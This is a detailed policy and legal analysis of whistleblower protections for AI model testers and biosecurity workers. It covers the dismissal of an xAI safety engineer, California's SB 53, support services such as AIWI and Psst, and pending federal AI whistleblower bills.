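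Kim says he complained repeatedly from December 2024 that xAI was neglecting safety. He warned that its model, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and proposed stronger tests and training it to refuse dangerous questions. In August 2025 he sent the legal department a report finding that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups. He updated Musk on Friday 12 September and planned to present his findings the following week. On Monday 15 September, his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him.

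He could not rely on SB 53, which took effect more than three months later. His lawyers instead had to present his safety concerns as reports of illegal conduct under section 1102.5. They cite these laws, among others:

- a federal crime of distributing information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction
- a California provision that nobody should suffer discrimination in the design or use of AI
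- state laws against unfair competition and misleading consumers

The first law is hard to apply here. The complaint refers to users whom xAI "knew or had reason to know" meant to commit violence, but the part of the federal statute that the complaint cites requires actual knowledge of the person's intention. A chatbot company seldom has such knowledge. The second reads more like a statement of principle than a rule that a company can break. The consumer laws may help Kim more if xAI told customers that Grok was safe and unbiased. A reasonable belief that xAI had broken one of these laws would be enough, but a judge will still want to know which violation Kim was reporting.

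Kim's evidence that xAI dismissed him for reporting looks stronger, if a court accepts it. xAI dismissed him one working day after he spoke to Musk. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, allegedly joined the dismissal meeting by phone, objected, and told Kim later that night that Ba kept changing his explanation. Courts often treat changing explanations as a sign that the stated reason is false. Kim also sued under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which since 2024 has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected complaint. The presumption would cover his August report, and xAI would have to rebut it.

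xAI could answer with facts from the complaint itself. Kim had been making the same argument for nine months, during which the company kept him on and moved him to the safety team full-time, and he says Musk wanted proper safety testing. The complaint also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. That would be a second motive, but it need not defeat his claim, because a contributing factor does not have to be the only one.

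Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim now leads an AI safety think tank. Nobody appears to have brought a case under SB 53 yet, so no court has applied its tests for a covered employee or a catastrophic risk.

### Costs that the law does not repair

Legal disputes over retaliation can take years. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers in 2022 over an open letter that criticised Musk's sexual posts on social media. They sued in June 2024, and the company tried to move the case into private arbitration. On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could stay in open court, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. More than four years after the dismissals, no court has tested the engineers' allegations. A 2022 law on sexual harassment let them avoid arbitration,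 and Varona (2026), in *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*, reports that they did not have to "adequately allege" harassment to use it. A tester who had signed the same kind of arbitration agreement and reported a biological danger could not use that law.

Temporary orders under SB 53 are faster, and a court must grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer has retaliated. But according to the text on FindLaw, the order cannot stop the developer from dismissing an employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". A company that accuses the tester of leaking or of mistreating a colleague will say this exception applies, so the judge may have to examine the disputed reason at the start.

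**Equity.** A court can calculate lost salary fairly easily. Shares in a private company are harder to value, and unvested shares are harder still because the employee might have left before earning them. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a judge might dismiss the shares' value as speculative. In Kim's case, much may depend on the date used to value them. SpaceX acquired xAI after his dismissal, and by the time he sued, SpaceX was planning what his lawyers called the largest stock market flotation in history. If he wins, the two sides may disagree by a very large sum over what he lost.

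**Immigration status.** A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Under § 4712, an inspector general has 180 days just to report on a complaint. If the technician is on an H-1B, she could win an order to return to the laboratory after she has already had to leave the country. Beri and Baker suggest offering S visas to whistleblowers from abroad. The United States gives these visas to people who help with certain investigations, so they might help someone who has evidence of a crime, but they were not designed for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

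Only a few companies train frontier models, and their staff often know one another. If a rival quietly decides not to interview the tester, she can prove little. Only a handful of groups study the technician's virus, so she may have the same problem if her next job depends on a reference from the head of the laboratory. Some people do well after reporting. Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian utility, received $2.5 million and built a career on the case. But she was one of the few people in Beri and Baker's sample who had never worked for the organisation they exposed, so she had no job there to lose.

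**Legal fees.** In *Murray*, the trial court awarded Murray about $900,000 in damages and nearly $1.8 million for his lawyers. Both awards depended on the verdict that the appeals court threw out. Some lawyers will wait until a case ends to be paid, but they are more likely to take cases with a large expected award. A junior technician with a modest salary and a new job elsewhere may have a good claim that is worth too little to attract them. Defence funds can pay some of the legal fees in such cases.

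**Isolation and health.** Thirteen of the 26 people Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed reported stress-related health problems, including panic attacks, insomnia and anxiety. The group was small, and all of them had been through years of fraud litigation. But social strain can begin well before a lawsuit. In 47 to 77 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower faced social pressure not to report, such as a workplace that strongly discouraged it. Confidentiality can add to the isolation, because the tester may be unable to tell friends, or even a therapist, what she found and why it frightens her. Some courts award money for distress. A jury did so for Becky McClain, six years after she had gone on medical leave.

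## What can support services offer when the law is unclear?

Support services can give a worried employee confidential advice, an expert's view of the danger and sometimes money, but they cannot make up for a lack of legal protection. A lawyer can still tell her which facts would improve her position and which mistakes would ruin it.

AI workers can choose from several services with expertise in their industry. None of the services described here specialises in biosecurity, so laboratory workers may struggle to find an adviser who understands their work, even though many have better legal protection than AI workers. The table draws on AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory for AI staff, and on the services' own terms.

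| Service | What it mainly offers | Whom it accepts | Cost to the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) | Expert opinions and referrals | People who work on frontier AI | Free |
| Whistleblower Aid | Legal representation | People in technology, government, business and national security | Free, except for a share of any reward |
| Government Accountability Project | Legal representation | People who report government or corporate misconduct | Reduced rates, or free for unemployed clients without money |
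| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Legal advice and grants for legal costs | AI insiders, including contractors, with legal problems in the US | Free |
| Psst | Secure storage, legal advice and grants | Mainly technology workers and US government staff | Free |
| The Signals Network | Practical, psychological, legal and financial help | Whistleblowers in technology, healthcare, business and government | Free |
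| Protect | Advice on British whistleblowing law | Workers in the UK | Free |

AIWI and Psst were clearly active in 2026. AIWI published its analysis of the federal AI bill in July, and Psst listed a legal fellow for that summer. AIWI's directory presents the other services as open to callers. AIWI also lists LASST's fund as making grants, but *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a Civic Tech Field Guide directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks the fund as inactive. A caller should ask LASST whether the fund still has money to give before relying on it.

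AIWI's directory lists services for technology, national security, human rights, and misconduct by companies and governments, but none for biosecurity. Such services may still exist, since the directory is meant for AI staff. The closest match is LASST, which works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. It has brought virologists and epidemiologists together to file court briefs against irresponsible research on dangerous pathogens, but its whistleblower fund covers only AI.

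### Finding a lawyer

Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and about half its cases concern technology. A caller becomes a client only after proving her identity and then signing a paper agreement, but Whistleblower Aid regards everything she tells it as privileged, even if it turns her down. It can lend clients secure devices, help temporarily with rent or a mortgage, and arrange counselling.

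It is less clear how readily Whistleblower Aid would take a case about a danger that involves no lawbreaking. Its website defines whistleblowing as exposing "government and corporate law breaking". But its profile on AIWI's site also invites people with evidence of threats to public safety, so the AI tester would have good reason to apply.

The Government Accountability Project has helped more than 8,000 whistleblowers in over 40 years. According to AIWI's *Government Accountability Project*, it has studied legal protection in frontier AI, though technology is not its focus. It receives hundreds of requests a year and cannot accept every case that fits its mission. If a client is unemployed and has no resources, it represents her for free until she finds work. It asks clients to contribute to the costs if a retaliation claim reaches active litigation. A tester who is still employed may therefore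 have to pay for early advice that could help her keep her job.

Private firms may charge by the hour, take a share of any money they recover or agree a flat fee. The Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide, explains that a flat fee makes the cost certain but is impractical when nobody can predict how long a case will last. A flat fee could therefore suit someone who wants a lawyer to review her contract and first report, but not someone about to sue.

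An AI worker whose evidence is classified might start with WHISPeR, a free legal programme for national security whistleblowers. In Britain, Protect handles about 3,000 cases a year. Its advisers are legally qualified, but AIWI notes that it is not a law firm, so a caller should ask whether legal privilege will cover the conversation.

### Asking an expert without revealing secrets

Before the tester sees a lawyer, she may want to know whether other specialists would find her results alarming. In December 2024, AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched its Third Opinion service for people in this position. OAISIS described the service in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) as a way for AI staff to put technical, ethical and organisational concerns to independent experts.

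AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains the process:

1. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify her or her employer.
2. She submits it from a personal device through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. AIWI does not store an email address, so she must log in again to check for replies.
3. AIWI refines the question with her, usually in an anonymous call, and they discuss which experts to approach.
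4. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. Their answers can take several weeks.
5. She can ask follow-up questions, stop, or ask AIWI to connect her with a legal organisation. AIWI deletes the exchange after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, who learns that his lab does not publish the results of its model tests. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. AIWI helps him ask instead which factors should determine whether a lab publishes its results, and what leading labs have done. He can then apply the answers to facts that only he knows.

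The tester could do the same. She might ask how much help with a biological weapon should stop a company from releasing a model, and how testers should compare that help with what a novice could find online. She would not need to mention the model she tested, her prompts or its answers.

A detailed question is more likely to get a useful answer, but also to identify the person asking. If only three companies run a certain test, naming that test narrows the search to their staff. AIWI advises people to imagine a well-informed colleague reading the question, and to disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

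The answers could later help the tester show that her belief was reasonable, but only if she keeps a copy. Her employer might then demand that copy in a lawsuit. It may be safer for a lawyer to consult the expert, since AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* notes that lawyers can bring in technical experts under privilege. For the privilege to apply, American courts generally require that the expert be helping the lawyer give legal advice.

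Third Opinion accepts only questions about frontier AI. A virologist or a DNA screener would need a lawyer willing to find a biosafety specialist, or would have to approach a specialist herself without the protection of legal privilege.

### Which conversations are privileged

Legal privilege normally prevents an opponent from forcing a client or her lawyer to reveal what they told each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. In the United States, people who are not lawyers generally may not give legal advice, and conversations with them are rarely privileged unless they are working for a lawyer. AIWI tells people who want a referral not to describe their concern, because a court could later order AIWI to disclose the conversation.

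Psst employs lawyers and runs an encrypted online store called the Safe. Psst gives a person who deposits information three choices:

- ask Psst's lawyers for advice immediately
- keep the information encrypted unless someone else deposits something related, and then speak to a lawyer
- store a dated record privately for later

A depositor who chooses either of the options that involve a lawyer confirms that she is seeking legal advice, and Psst relies on that confirmation as the basis for legal privilege. A private record may not be privileged, because she has not yet asked a lawyer for anything. Its date could help her prove when she first noticed a problem, but her employer might be able to obtain the record.

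Psst matches deposits by company and area of work, and leaves those two details unencrypted so that its lawyers can see them. If two people match and both have asked for advice when that happens, a lawyer contacts each of them separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they later decide to act together. Psst aims to arrange a consultation within five days for anyone who doesn't want to wait for a match.

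Wilson and colleagues, who include two of Psst's lawyers, use Boeing to explain why matching could help. They argue that Boeing could dismiss individual complaints more easily because employees with concerns did not know about one another. Ten more employees voiced concerns after the whistleblower Joshua Dean died. In an AI company, a tester might know the test results while an engineer knows who approved the release. But a match requires a second person to make a deposit, which may happen too late or not at all.

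The Safe has other limits. TIME points out that a lawyer at Psst has access to the decryption key, so an opponent could sue to get it. Psst promises to fight any such attempt. Psst also needs to verify that a depositor works where she claims to, and Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has designed a way to do this while revealing as little as possible about her.

### Who pays when the outcome is uncertain

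According to AIWI, legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. A lawyer who works on contingency, paid only if she wins, has to cover the cost of the cases she loses. If a case will take $100,000 of her time, she needs a fee of at least $125,000 to break even on average with an 80 per cent chance of winning, and at least $250,000 with a 40 per cent chance. Doubt about whether a statute covers the client can therefore make a case unaffordable for the lawyer even if the client's story is convincing.

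A statute that makes a losing employer pay the winner's legal fees does not fully solve this problem. Courts often base such awards on a lawyer's normal rates, which do not compensate her for similar cases she lost.

Rewards can attract lawyers to fraud cases, but they are paid out of penalties, and a danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty. The False Claims Act gives the whistleblower roughly 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, and she pays her lawyer from that share. AIWI's guidance misleadingly describes the 15 to 30 per cent as going to the lawyer. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written for companies, reports reduced enforcement by the SEC and the Justice Department and lower whistleblower awards. If that continues, lawyers who depend on rewards will probably become more selective.

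Charities can pay for cases that would not make a lawyer any money. AIWI's *LASST* lists lawyers' fees, court costs, responses to subpoenas and technical experts for legal work among the expenses the fund covers. Whistleblowers do not have to prove financial need, and the fund can also help journalists and relatives who support them. However, it prefers to reimburse expenses, which is little use to someone who has no savings and needs to pay a lawyer in advance.

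LASST does not pay for living expenses, security or mental health care. Psst and The Signals Network can, though AIWI says Psst has only a small defence fund. The Signals Network can arrange safe housing, media advice and counselling, but it does not cover long-term living costs. It supported about 40 cases in a recent year, a third of them in technology. Few callers will need safe housing, but four of the 30 well-known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied received death threats.

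All three funds choose which cases to support. AIWI recommends approaching one fund at a time, partly to limit how many people know about a case, and letting that fund bring in another if necessary. A caller close to a legal deadline may have to contact several at once.

### How unclear law changes the advice

Services do not publish the advice they give to individuals, so an outsider can only infer how legal uncertainty affects it. A careful lawyer would probably give a range of probabilities instead of telling the caller that the law protects her. Suppose the caller is a freelancer, and the lawyer thinks she has a 50 to 80 per cent chance of counting as an employee and a 40 to 70 per cent chance of showing that the danger is substantial and specific. If she must succeed on both points and they are independent, her chance of being protected is between 20 and 56 per cent, and she would still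 have to prove that the company retaliated.

These figures are invented, and no lawyer could estimate them precisely for a statute that courts have never applied. The calculation is still useful because it shows which uncertainty the caller can reduce. For example, the first range might rise to 90 per cent or more if she finds a contract showing that a staffing agency employs her, while more research into the model would not change it.

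The lawyer would also look for a violation of law to report, because many statutes protect only reports of violations. AIWI openly encourages this and suggests that a company that fails to adopt reasonable safeguards might be liable under SB 53, California's computer crime law, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the Wire Act. SB 53 is promising if the company broke its own safety framework. The other laws are much weaker options for the tester, since releasing a model that might help with a biological weapon is not computer hacking or illegal betting, the Wire Act's main subject.

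Building a report around a weak violation can backfire. The employer may persuade a court that the caller did not reasonably believe any law had been broken, and the official who reads her report may investigate the minor violation and overlook the danger. A better report would describe the danger fully and then identify any law that she honestly believes the company has violated.

The help a caller can get depends on where the service's lawyers are licensed, as well as where the caller lives. Psst's *About Us* lists a legal director licensed in California and a staff attorney licensed in New York and Washington, D.C. They may be able to discuss federal law with a caller in Texas, but the caller will probably need a Texas lawyer for a claim under state law. Psst tries to refer callers to local employment lawyers.

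### When the helper could be liable

Under American trade secret law, someone who helps a whistleblower may be liable if she acquires confidential information and knows, or has reason to know, that the sender broke a duty to keep it secret. Whistleblower Aid warns that people who receive leaked confidential or classified information may be prosecuted or sued.

The federal immunity does not cover people who show trade secrets to a charity's technical adviser, an outside expert or a journalist. A court can also remove a lawyer from a case for misusing an opponent's confidential documents, and the caller would then have to find a new lawyer.

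This risk probably explains why the services ask for so little at first. LASST does not want a first message to contain anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality, be classified or be illegal to share. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, Psst asks for details of the concern but no documents. The Signals Network refuses attachments and asks the person to give a short timeline and say what help she needs and what she hopes to achieve.

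None of these rules mentions hazardous biological information. A virologist could follow the ban on attachments and still type a dangerous method into the message. A helper without biological training might forward the message to colleagues without recognising the danger. Services that expect calls from laboratories should tell people at the start to leave out genetic sequences and experimental methods.

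An American caller who sends technical details abroad could also be making an illegal export if US export controls cover those details. This risk applies to messages sent to AIWI, which keeps Third Opinion's server in Germany, or to Psst's legal director, who is based in the United Kingdom. The caller can avoid it by leaving out methods.

### A contract model tester in Texas

Suppose a freelancer in Texas finds that a California company's model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the company releases the model without breaking any law.

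She creates a new encrypted email account on her own computer and writes to LASST or Psst. She says only that she tested an AI model under contract, is worried about a serious danger to the public and has not yet told anyone outside the company. If she first wants to know whether her results are alarming, she can ask Third Opinion a general question.

A lawyer would begin with her contract. Texas law gives private-sector workers very little help, because the state's general whistleblower statute covers public employees and its courts recognise only a narrow exception for workers dismissed solely for refusing to commit an illegal act. California's whistleblower statutes protect employees, so they may not cover her even if California law governs the contract. If she is truly an independent contractor, the lawyer might put her chance of winning a retaliation claim close to zero. The company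 may not need to dismiss her, since it can stop offering her work.

Her position would be better if a staffing agency employed her and either the agency or the developer had a federal contract, because § 4712 might then apply.

She would have these options left:

- **Warn the company in writing.** This might get the model fixed, but it also tells the company who raised the problem.
- **Ask a lawyer to send a short anonymous report to California's Attorney General.** Anonymity would be her main protection, though a weak one if the test team was small.
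- **Report to the SEC through a lawyer.** This makes sense only if the company misled investors. The SEC accepts anonymous tips from people with lawyers, and she could qualify for a reward.
- **Wait.** She can keep a dated note of what she saw, without taking any company files, and act later if the company ignores other warnings.

A lawyer would probably advise her not to contact the press, because she could be sued for breaking her confidentiality agreement and would have almost no statutory defence. If LASST is still making grants, she should ask it to pay for a contract review before she reports anything. Money for a retaliation claim would be much less useful to her.

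### A grant-funded university virologist

Suppose a virologist is employed by a private university on an NIH grant. She thinks her laboratory is not safe enough for an approved experiment meant to make an influenza virus spread more easily between mammals. The university has broken no rule that she knows of.

She has a much stronger legal position than the tester, but fewer services are designed for her. LASST's fund and Third Opinion deal only with AI, and Psst prioritizes technology and government workers. She could try the Government Accountability Project, Whistleblower Aid or The Signals Network. *New legal aid fund for sleuths* (Else, 2024) reported that an investor had pledged $1 million in 2024 for legal aid to science whistleblowers, but it is unclear whether that money is still available or would cover a safety report.

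Her lawyer would not need to look so hard for a violation, because § 4712 also covers dangers. The main question is whether her concern is specific enough. A general objection to such experiments would probably fail, but she has a strong case if the laboratory lacks a particular airlock or if staff have twice left the room without decontaminating their equipment.

The lawyer could ask a biosafety specialist what containment such work requires and which failures should stop it. The specialist does not need to know the virus's sequence or the changes the laboratory plans to make. The answer may help the virologist identify a specific danger behind her general fear, or persuade her that the existing precautions are adequate.

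She can then report to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services and send a copy to the university's compliance office. If the university punishes her and her lawyer wants to use the federal workplace safety law as well as § 4712, the lawyer would have to meet the safety law's 30-day deadline.

Money may still be a problem, because her likely damages may be too small to attract a private lawyer. If she still has her job, the Government Accountability Project would normally charge her its reduced rate. She could sensibly spend her own money on an hour or two of legal advice before she writes the report.

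### An employee of a private DNA-synthesis company

Suppose a screener in California learns that her employer has shipped part of a dangerous virus to a customer whose identity nobody checked. The company has no federal contracts, and skipping the check may not have broken any law.

Neither LASST's fund nor Third Opinion would normally take her case, unless the problem lay in a frontier AI model the company used. Psst describes its field as technology, and she would have to ask whether that includes biotechnology. The Government Accountability Project and Whistleblower Aid both take corporate misconduct cases. Her first message should mention the skipped check and the date, but not the sequence or the customer's name.

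Her lawyer would look for a violation, because section 1102.5 protects her only if she reports one. Several questions could produce one:

- Is the fragment itself regulated? Federal select agent rules cover some genetic material that can produce an infectious virus.
- Did the company send it abroad without a required export licence?
- Did the company tell customers or investors that it screened every order?
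- Does she have reason to think that the customer is committing a crime?

Section 1102.5 can protect a report about someone other than her employer, so she might have protection if she tells the FBI that she suspects the customer of trying to make a biological weapon. A missing identity check alone would not make that suspicion reasonable, but a false name, a fake laboratory address and an order split into small pieces might.

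If the company is publicly traded and misled investors about its screening, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could also protect a report to her supervisor. A lawyer might then take the case without charge, hoping for a share of an SEC reward. If none of the questions reveals a violation, she could still suggest a better procedure to her manager or send the government an anonymous warning, but she might have no claim if the company fired her.

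The screener may not have time for a full legal review, because the customer may already have the DNA. A virologist reporting an experiment planned for next month can often wait a week. If the screener has good reason to fear an attack, she should contact the FBI immediately and speak to a lawyer the same day. Psst's five-day target for arranging a consultation would be too slow, though Psst offers a faster contact for urgent cases.

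## Would the pending US bills close the gap?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close most of the gap in every state for people paid by AI companies, including freelancers. It would do little for unpaid outside testers and nothing for most laboratory workers. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026, and it will expire unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

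### Who could report, and about what

The Senate version of the bill (S. 1792; House companion H.R. 3460) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. The employer can be any person or business that pays them for work, not just an AI company, and there is no threshold for revenue or computing power. Under the bill, the freelance tester in Texas, who has almost no chance of winning a retaliation claim today, could bring one against a developer that stopped giving her work because she had reported a danger.

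A tester employed by a staffing agency might be less protected than a freelancer whom the developer pays directly. The agency could not punish her for reporting, but the developer could argue that it is not her employer because it pays the agency rather than her.

Both could report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art or more advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI board members in a memo that foreign actors could steal model weights. His memo would probably have qualified even if the company had broken no law.

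They could also report an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover a report about a model that gives expert guidance on conventional explosives, which SB 53 excludes. The Californian server engineer, whom SB 53 leaves out because she has no safety role, could make that report. The danger can arise while a company is still developing a model, so the bill also covers models the public never sees.

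The reporter must reasonably believe that she is describing a vulnerability or violation. Luskin describes this requirement as good faith, but under the text the belief must be reasonable as well as sincere.

She may tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she may tell a supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. Under § 4712, by contrast, the recipient's actual job matters. The bill does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups, so it would not have protected the three OpenAI researchers for sharing information with such a group.

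The bill protects only a "lawful act", and a company might argue that disclosing its trade secrets was unlawful. Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. The bill defines a poor response to a danger as an "AI violation" but does not prohibit such a response. A cautious lawyer would therefore assume that the immunity still does not cover reporting a danger that breaks no other law, and would keep trade secrets out of the first report.

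### How a claim would work

A worker who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, under the procedure for airline whistleblowers in section 42121(b) of title 49. Summaries of the bill tend to omit this deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit as six years, and Gitau and colleagues list six years from the retaliation or three from the discovery of the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten. Those periods apply to a later lawsuit. A worker who relied on them and waited four months to complain could lose her claim.

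She can sue in federal court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, unless her own bad faith caused the delay. Either side can ask for a jury. The option to go to court matters because very few employees won their cases at the department in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The bill uses the same favourable burden of proof as § 4712. If the tester wins, she gets her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay plus interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she uses them. Unlike the SpaceX engineers, a tester with a claim under this bill would not need a sexual harassment law to stay out of arbitration.

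### Are the gaps that campaigners identify real?

Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI, propose five groups of amendments to the bill, covering what people can report, who is protected, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. Most of the gaps they name are real, though the bill already partly fills some of them.

**What people can report.** They object mainly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say is new to federal whistleblower law. They argue that a reporter would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. An employer, they say, could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They overstate the reporter's burden, because a reasonable belief on both points is enough.

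The phrase causes a different problem for people who report quickly. Suppose the tester emails her manager an hour after seeing her results and the company fires her that afternoon. The company has not had time to respond to the danger, so its lawyers could argue that there was no failure for her to report. Deleting the phrase would solve this and is probably the most valuable change on the list.

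The bill also omits breaches of state law, although California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress in regulating AI. It would still protect an employee who reported the danger from a model released without the safeguards its developer had promised under SB 53, but not one who reported only a missed state filing deadline. Gitau and colleagues would also add state regulators to the permitted recipients, but the bill's phrase "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" is not limited to federal agencies, so a state attorney general probably qualifies already.

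The bill does not protect a worker who refuses to break the law. It protects people who assist an official investigation, but not someone who helps a colleague write her report.

The bill would give researchers at independent evaluation organisations some protection even when the developer pays neither them nor their employer. The violation they report need not be their employer's, so an evaluation organisation could not dismiss a researcher for telling Congress about a developer's violation. But the developer could end the researcher's access to its models, and a warning to the developer's staff would not count as an internal report.

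Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and would forbid retaliation by any organisation that can influence that person's work on the system. This would cover the researcher, but not academics who test public models without an invitation. Sayidali and colleagues want to protect those academics too. They accept that a company may fairly cut off someone who breaks its terms of service, but worry that it could use the same terms against someone who has found something inconvenient.

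**Penalties.** The bill would make an employer compensate the worker but would not fine the employer. AIWI's draft would let the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Individuals could be fined up to $10,000.

The draft also proposes prison sentences for managers who knowingly and wilfully retaliate, of up to one year, or up to five if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. The bill is mainly about such dangers, so the five-year maximum would apply to many of the cases it was written for. Existing federal law allows up to ten years, but only for retaliation against people who give law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence.

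**Remedies.** Whether "back pay" includes equity is uncertain. Gitau and colleagues point to *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. The median Anthropic engineer gets roughly half of her $557,000 pay in equity. If she were out of work for a year, double back pay would be about equal to her usual total pay if it covered only cash, and $1.1 million if it included equity. Neither figure includes shares due to vest in later years or any rise in share value after she left. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets workers recover equity that has already vested, but one added sentence could settle the question.

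For an employee on a work visa, the more urgent problem is staying in the country. A court might treat the withdrawal of her sponsorship as discrimination in the terms of her employment, but the Labor Department cannot give her permission to stay. AIWI's draft would require the Department of Homeland Security to grant her work authorisation and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. She would need documents that made a credible case of retaliation, but would not have to win her complaint first.

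The bill also leaves a real gap because it does nothing about a non-disclosure agreement until someone breaks it. AIWI proposes forbidding employers from imposing agreements that discourage reporting, as the SEC does under Rule 21F-17. A ban would help people who never consult a lawyer, but enforcement could be weak because AIWI's proposed clause does not itself name an agency to look for such agreements before anyone has suffered retaliation.

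Two other proposals would add less. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to restore a worker's job while her case continues. The airline procedure already requires the Labor Department to order provisional reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause, and an employer's objection does not suspend the order, though courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce it. AIWI also proposes a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of her report. That would help, but a worker can already use close timing to show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision.

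The bill does not protect disclosures to the public. AIWI's amendment would protect them on conditions like those in the EU directive, but would exclude classified information. The amendment would help most when the government ignores a warning, but it would also remove the limit on recipients that has made the bill easy for companies to accept.

### The defence bill amendment and two broader AI bills

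Senators Grassley and Coons tried a second route in June 2026. Their amendment, SA 6115, would add whistleblower protection to the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2027 financial year, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 200 amendments that senators submitted on 24 June. It was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it was available for a vote but the Senate had not taken it up.

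Sayidali and colleagues call its protections nearly identical to those in Grassley's bill, S. 1792. They also praise it for extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 has covered independent contractors since it was introduced.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office dated 2 June, covers much more than whistleblowing. Its section 113 has the same heading as the main section of Grassley's bill, and Sayidali and colleagues say the proposals share several strengths, including the reasonable-belief test and a bar on forced arbitration. They endorse the draft only "to an extent".

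Sections 111 and 112 of the draft cover transparency and independent audits. If these became binding duties, staff in every state would have more federal violations to report. Grassley's bill and California's section 1102.5 would then protect more reports, and the trade-secret immunity would cover more disclosures.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes do not include whistleblower protection. The new reporting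 duties would still help employees indirectly, because a company that hid an incident would be breaking federal law.

### What preemption would do to SB 53

Grassley's bill has no preemption clause, which would displace state law, so a Californian tester could probably use it alongside SB 53. The Supreme Court considered a similar overlap in *English v. General Electric* (1990), brought by Vera English, a laboratory technician who lost her job at a nuclear fuel plant after reporting radioactive contamination. The court held unanimously that the federal law protecting nuclear whistleblowers did not prevent her from also suing under state law.

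The broader bills raise the risk that federal law will preempt state laws, which now provide some of the protection for AI workers. Obernolte's draft has a subtitle called "Federalization and Federal Resources", and Bullock and Arnold describe him as the driving force behind a 2025 attempt to preempt state AI laws. He also introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

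A clause that displaced all state rules for frontier developers could remove SB 53's protection for covered employees, because that protection applies only to those companies. It could also remove the similar sections in Illinois's and Connecticut's new AI laws. California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and Illinois's general Whistleblower Act would probably survive, since they cover employers in every industry.

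Section 1102.5 would nevertheless protect fewer people in practice. If SB 53's safety duties disappeared, the server engineer would no longer be protected for reporting that her company had broken its published framework, unless Congress had created a similar federal duty. The tester would lose more, because if nobody had broken a law, she would again have to rely on the public-policy exception unless the same federal act protected reports of danger.

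Trahan's rewrite would preempt only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. That is much safer for whistleblowers, but it may be hard to apply. SB 53 is weaker than Grassley's bill on who can report and how serious the danger must be, but stronger on anonymous internal channels and temporary court orders. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that preserves every state law that protects whistleblowers.

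### Objections and replies

Employers worry that reports will expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill protects only reports made to government or within the company. That is a good answer to the fear that rivals will steal secrets, as long as officials keep what they receive secure.

Cost is another concern. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warns that companies may need to update their reporting channels, training and template agreements. Bullock and Arnold say the bill imposes no affirmative duties, since an employer complies simply by not retaliating. The bill does not require these updates, but careful companies will spend money on them anyway. Many of these companies will be ordinary businesses with no AI laboratory, because the bill covers any employer whose use of AI could break federal law or endanger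 the public.

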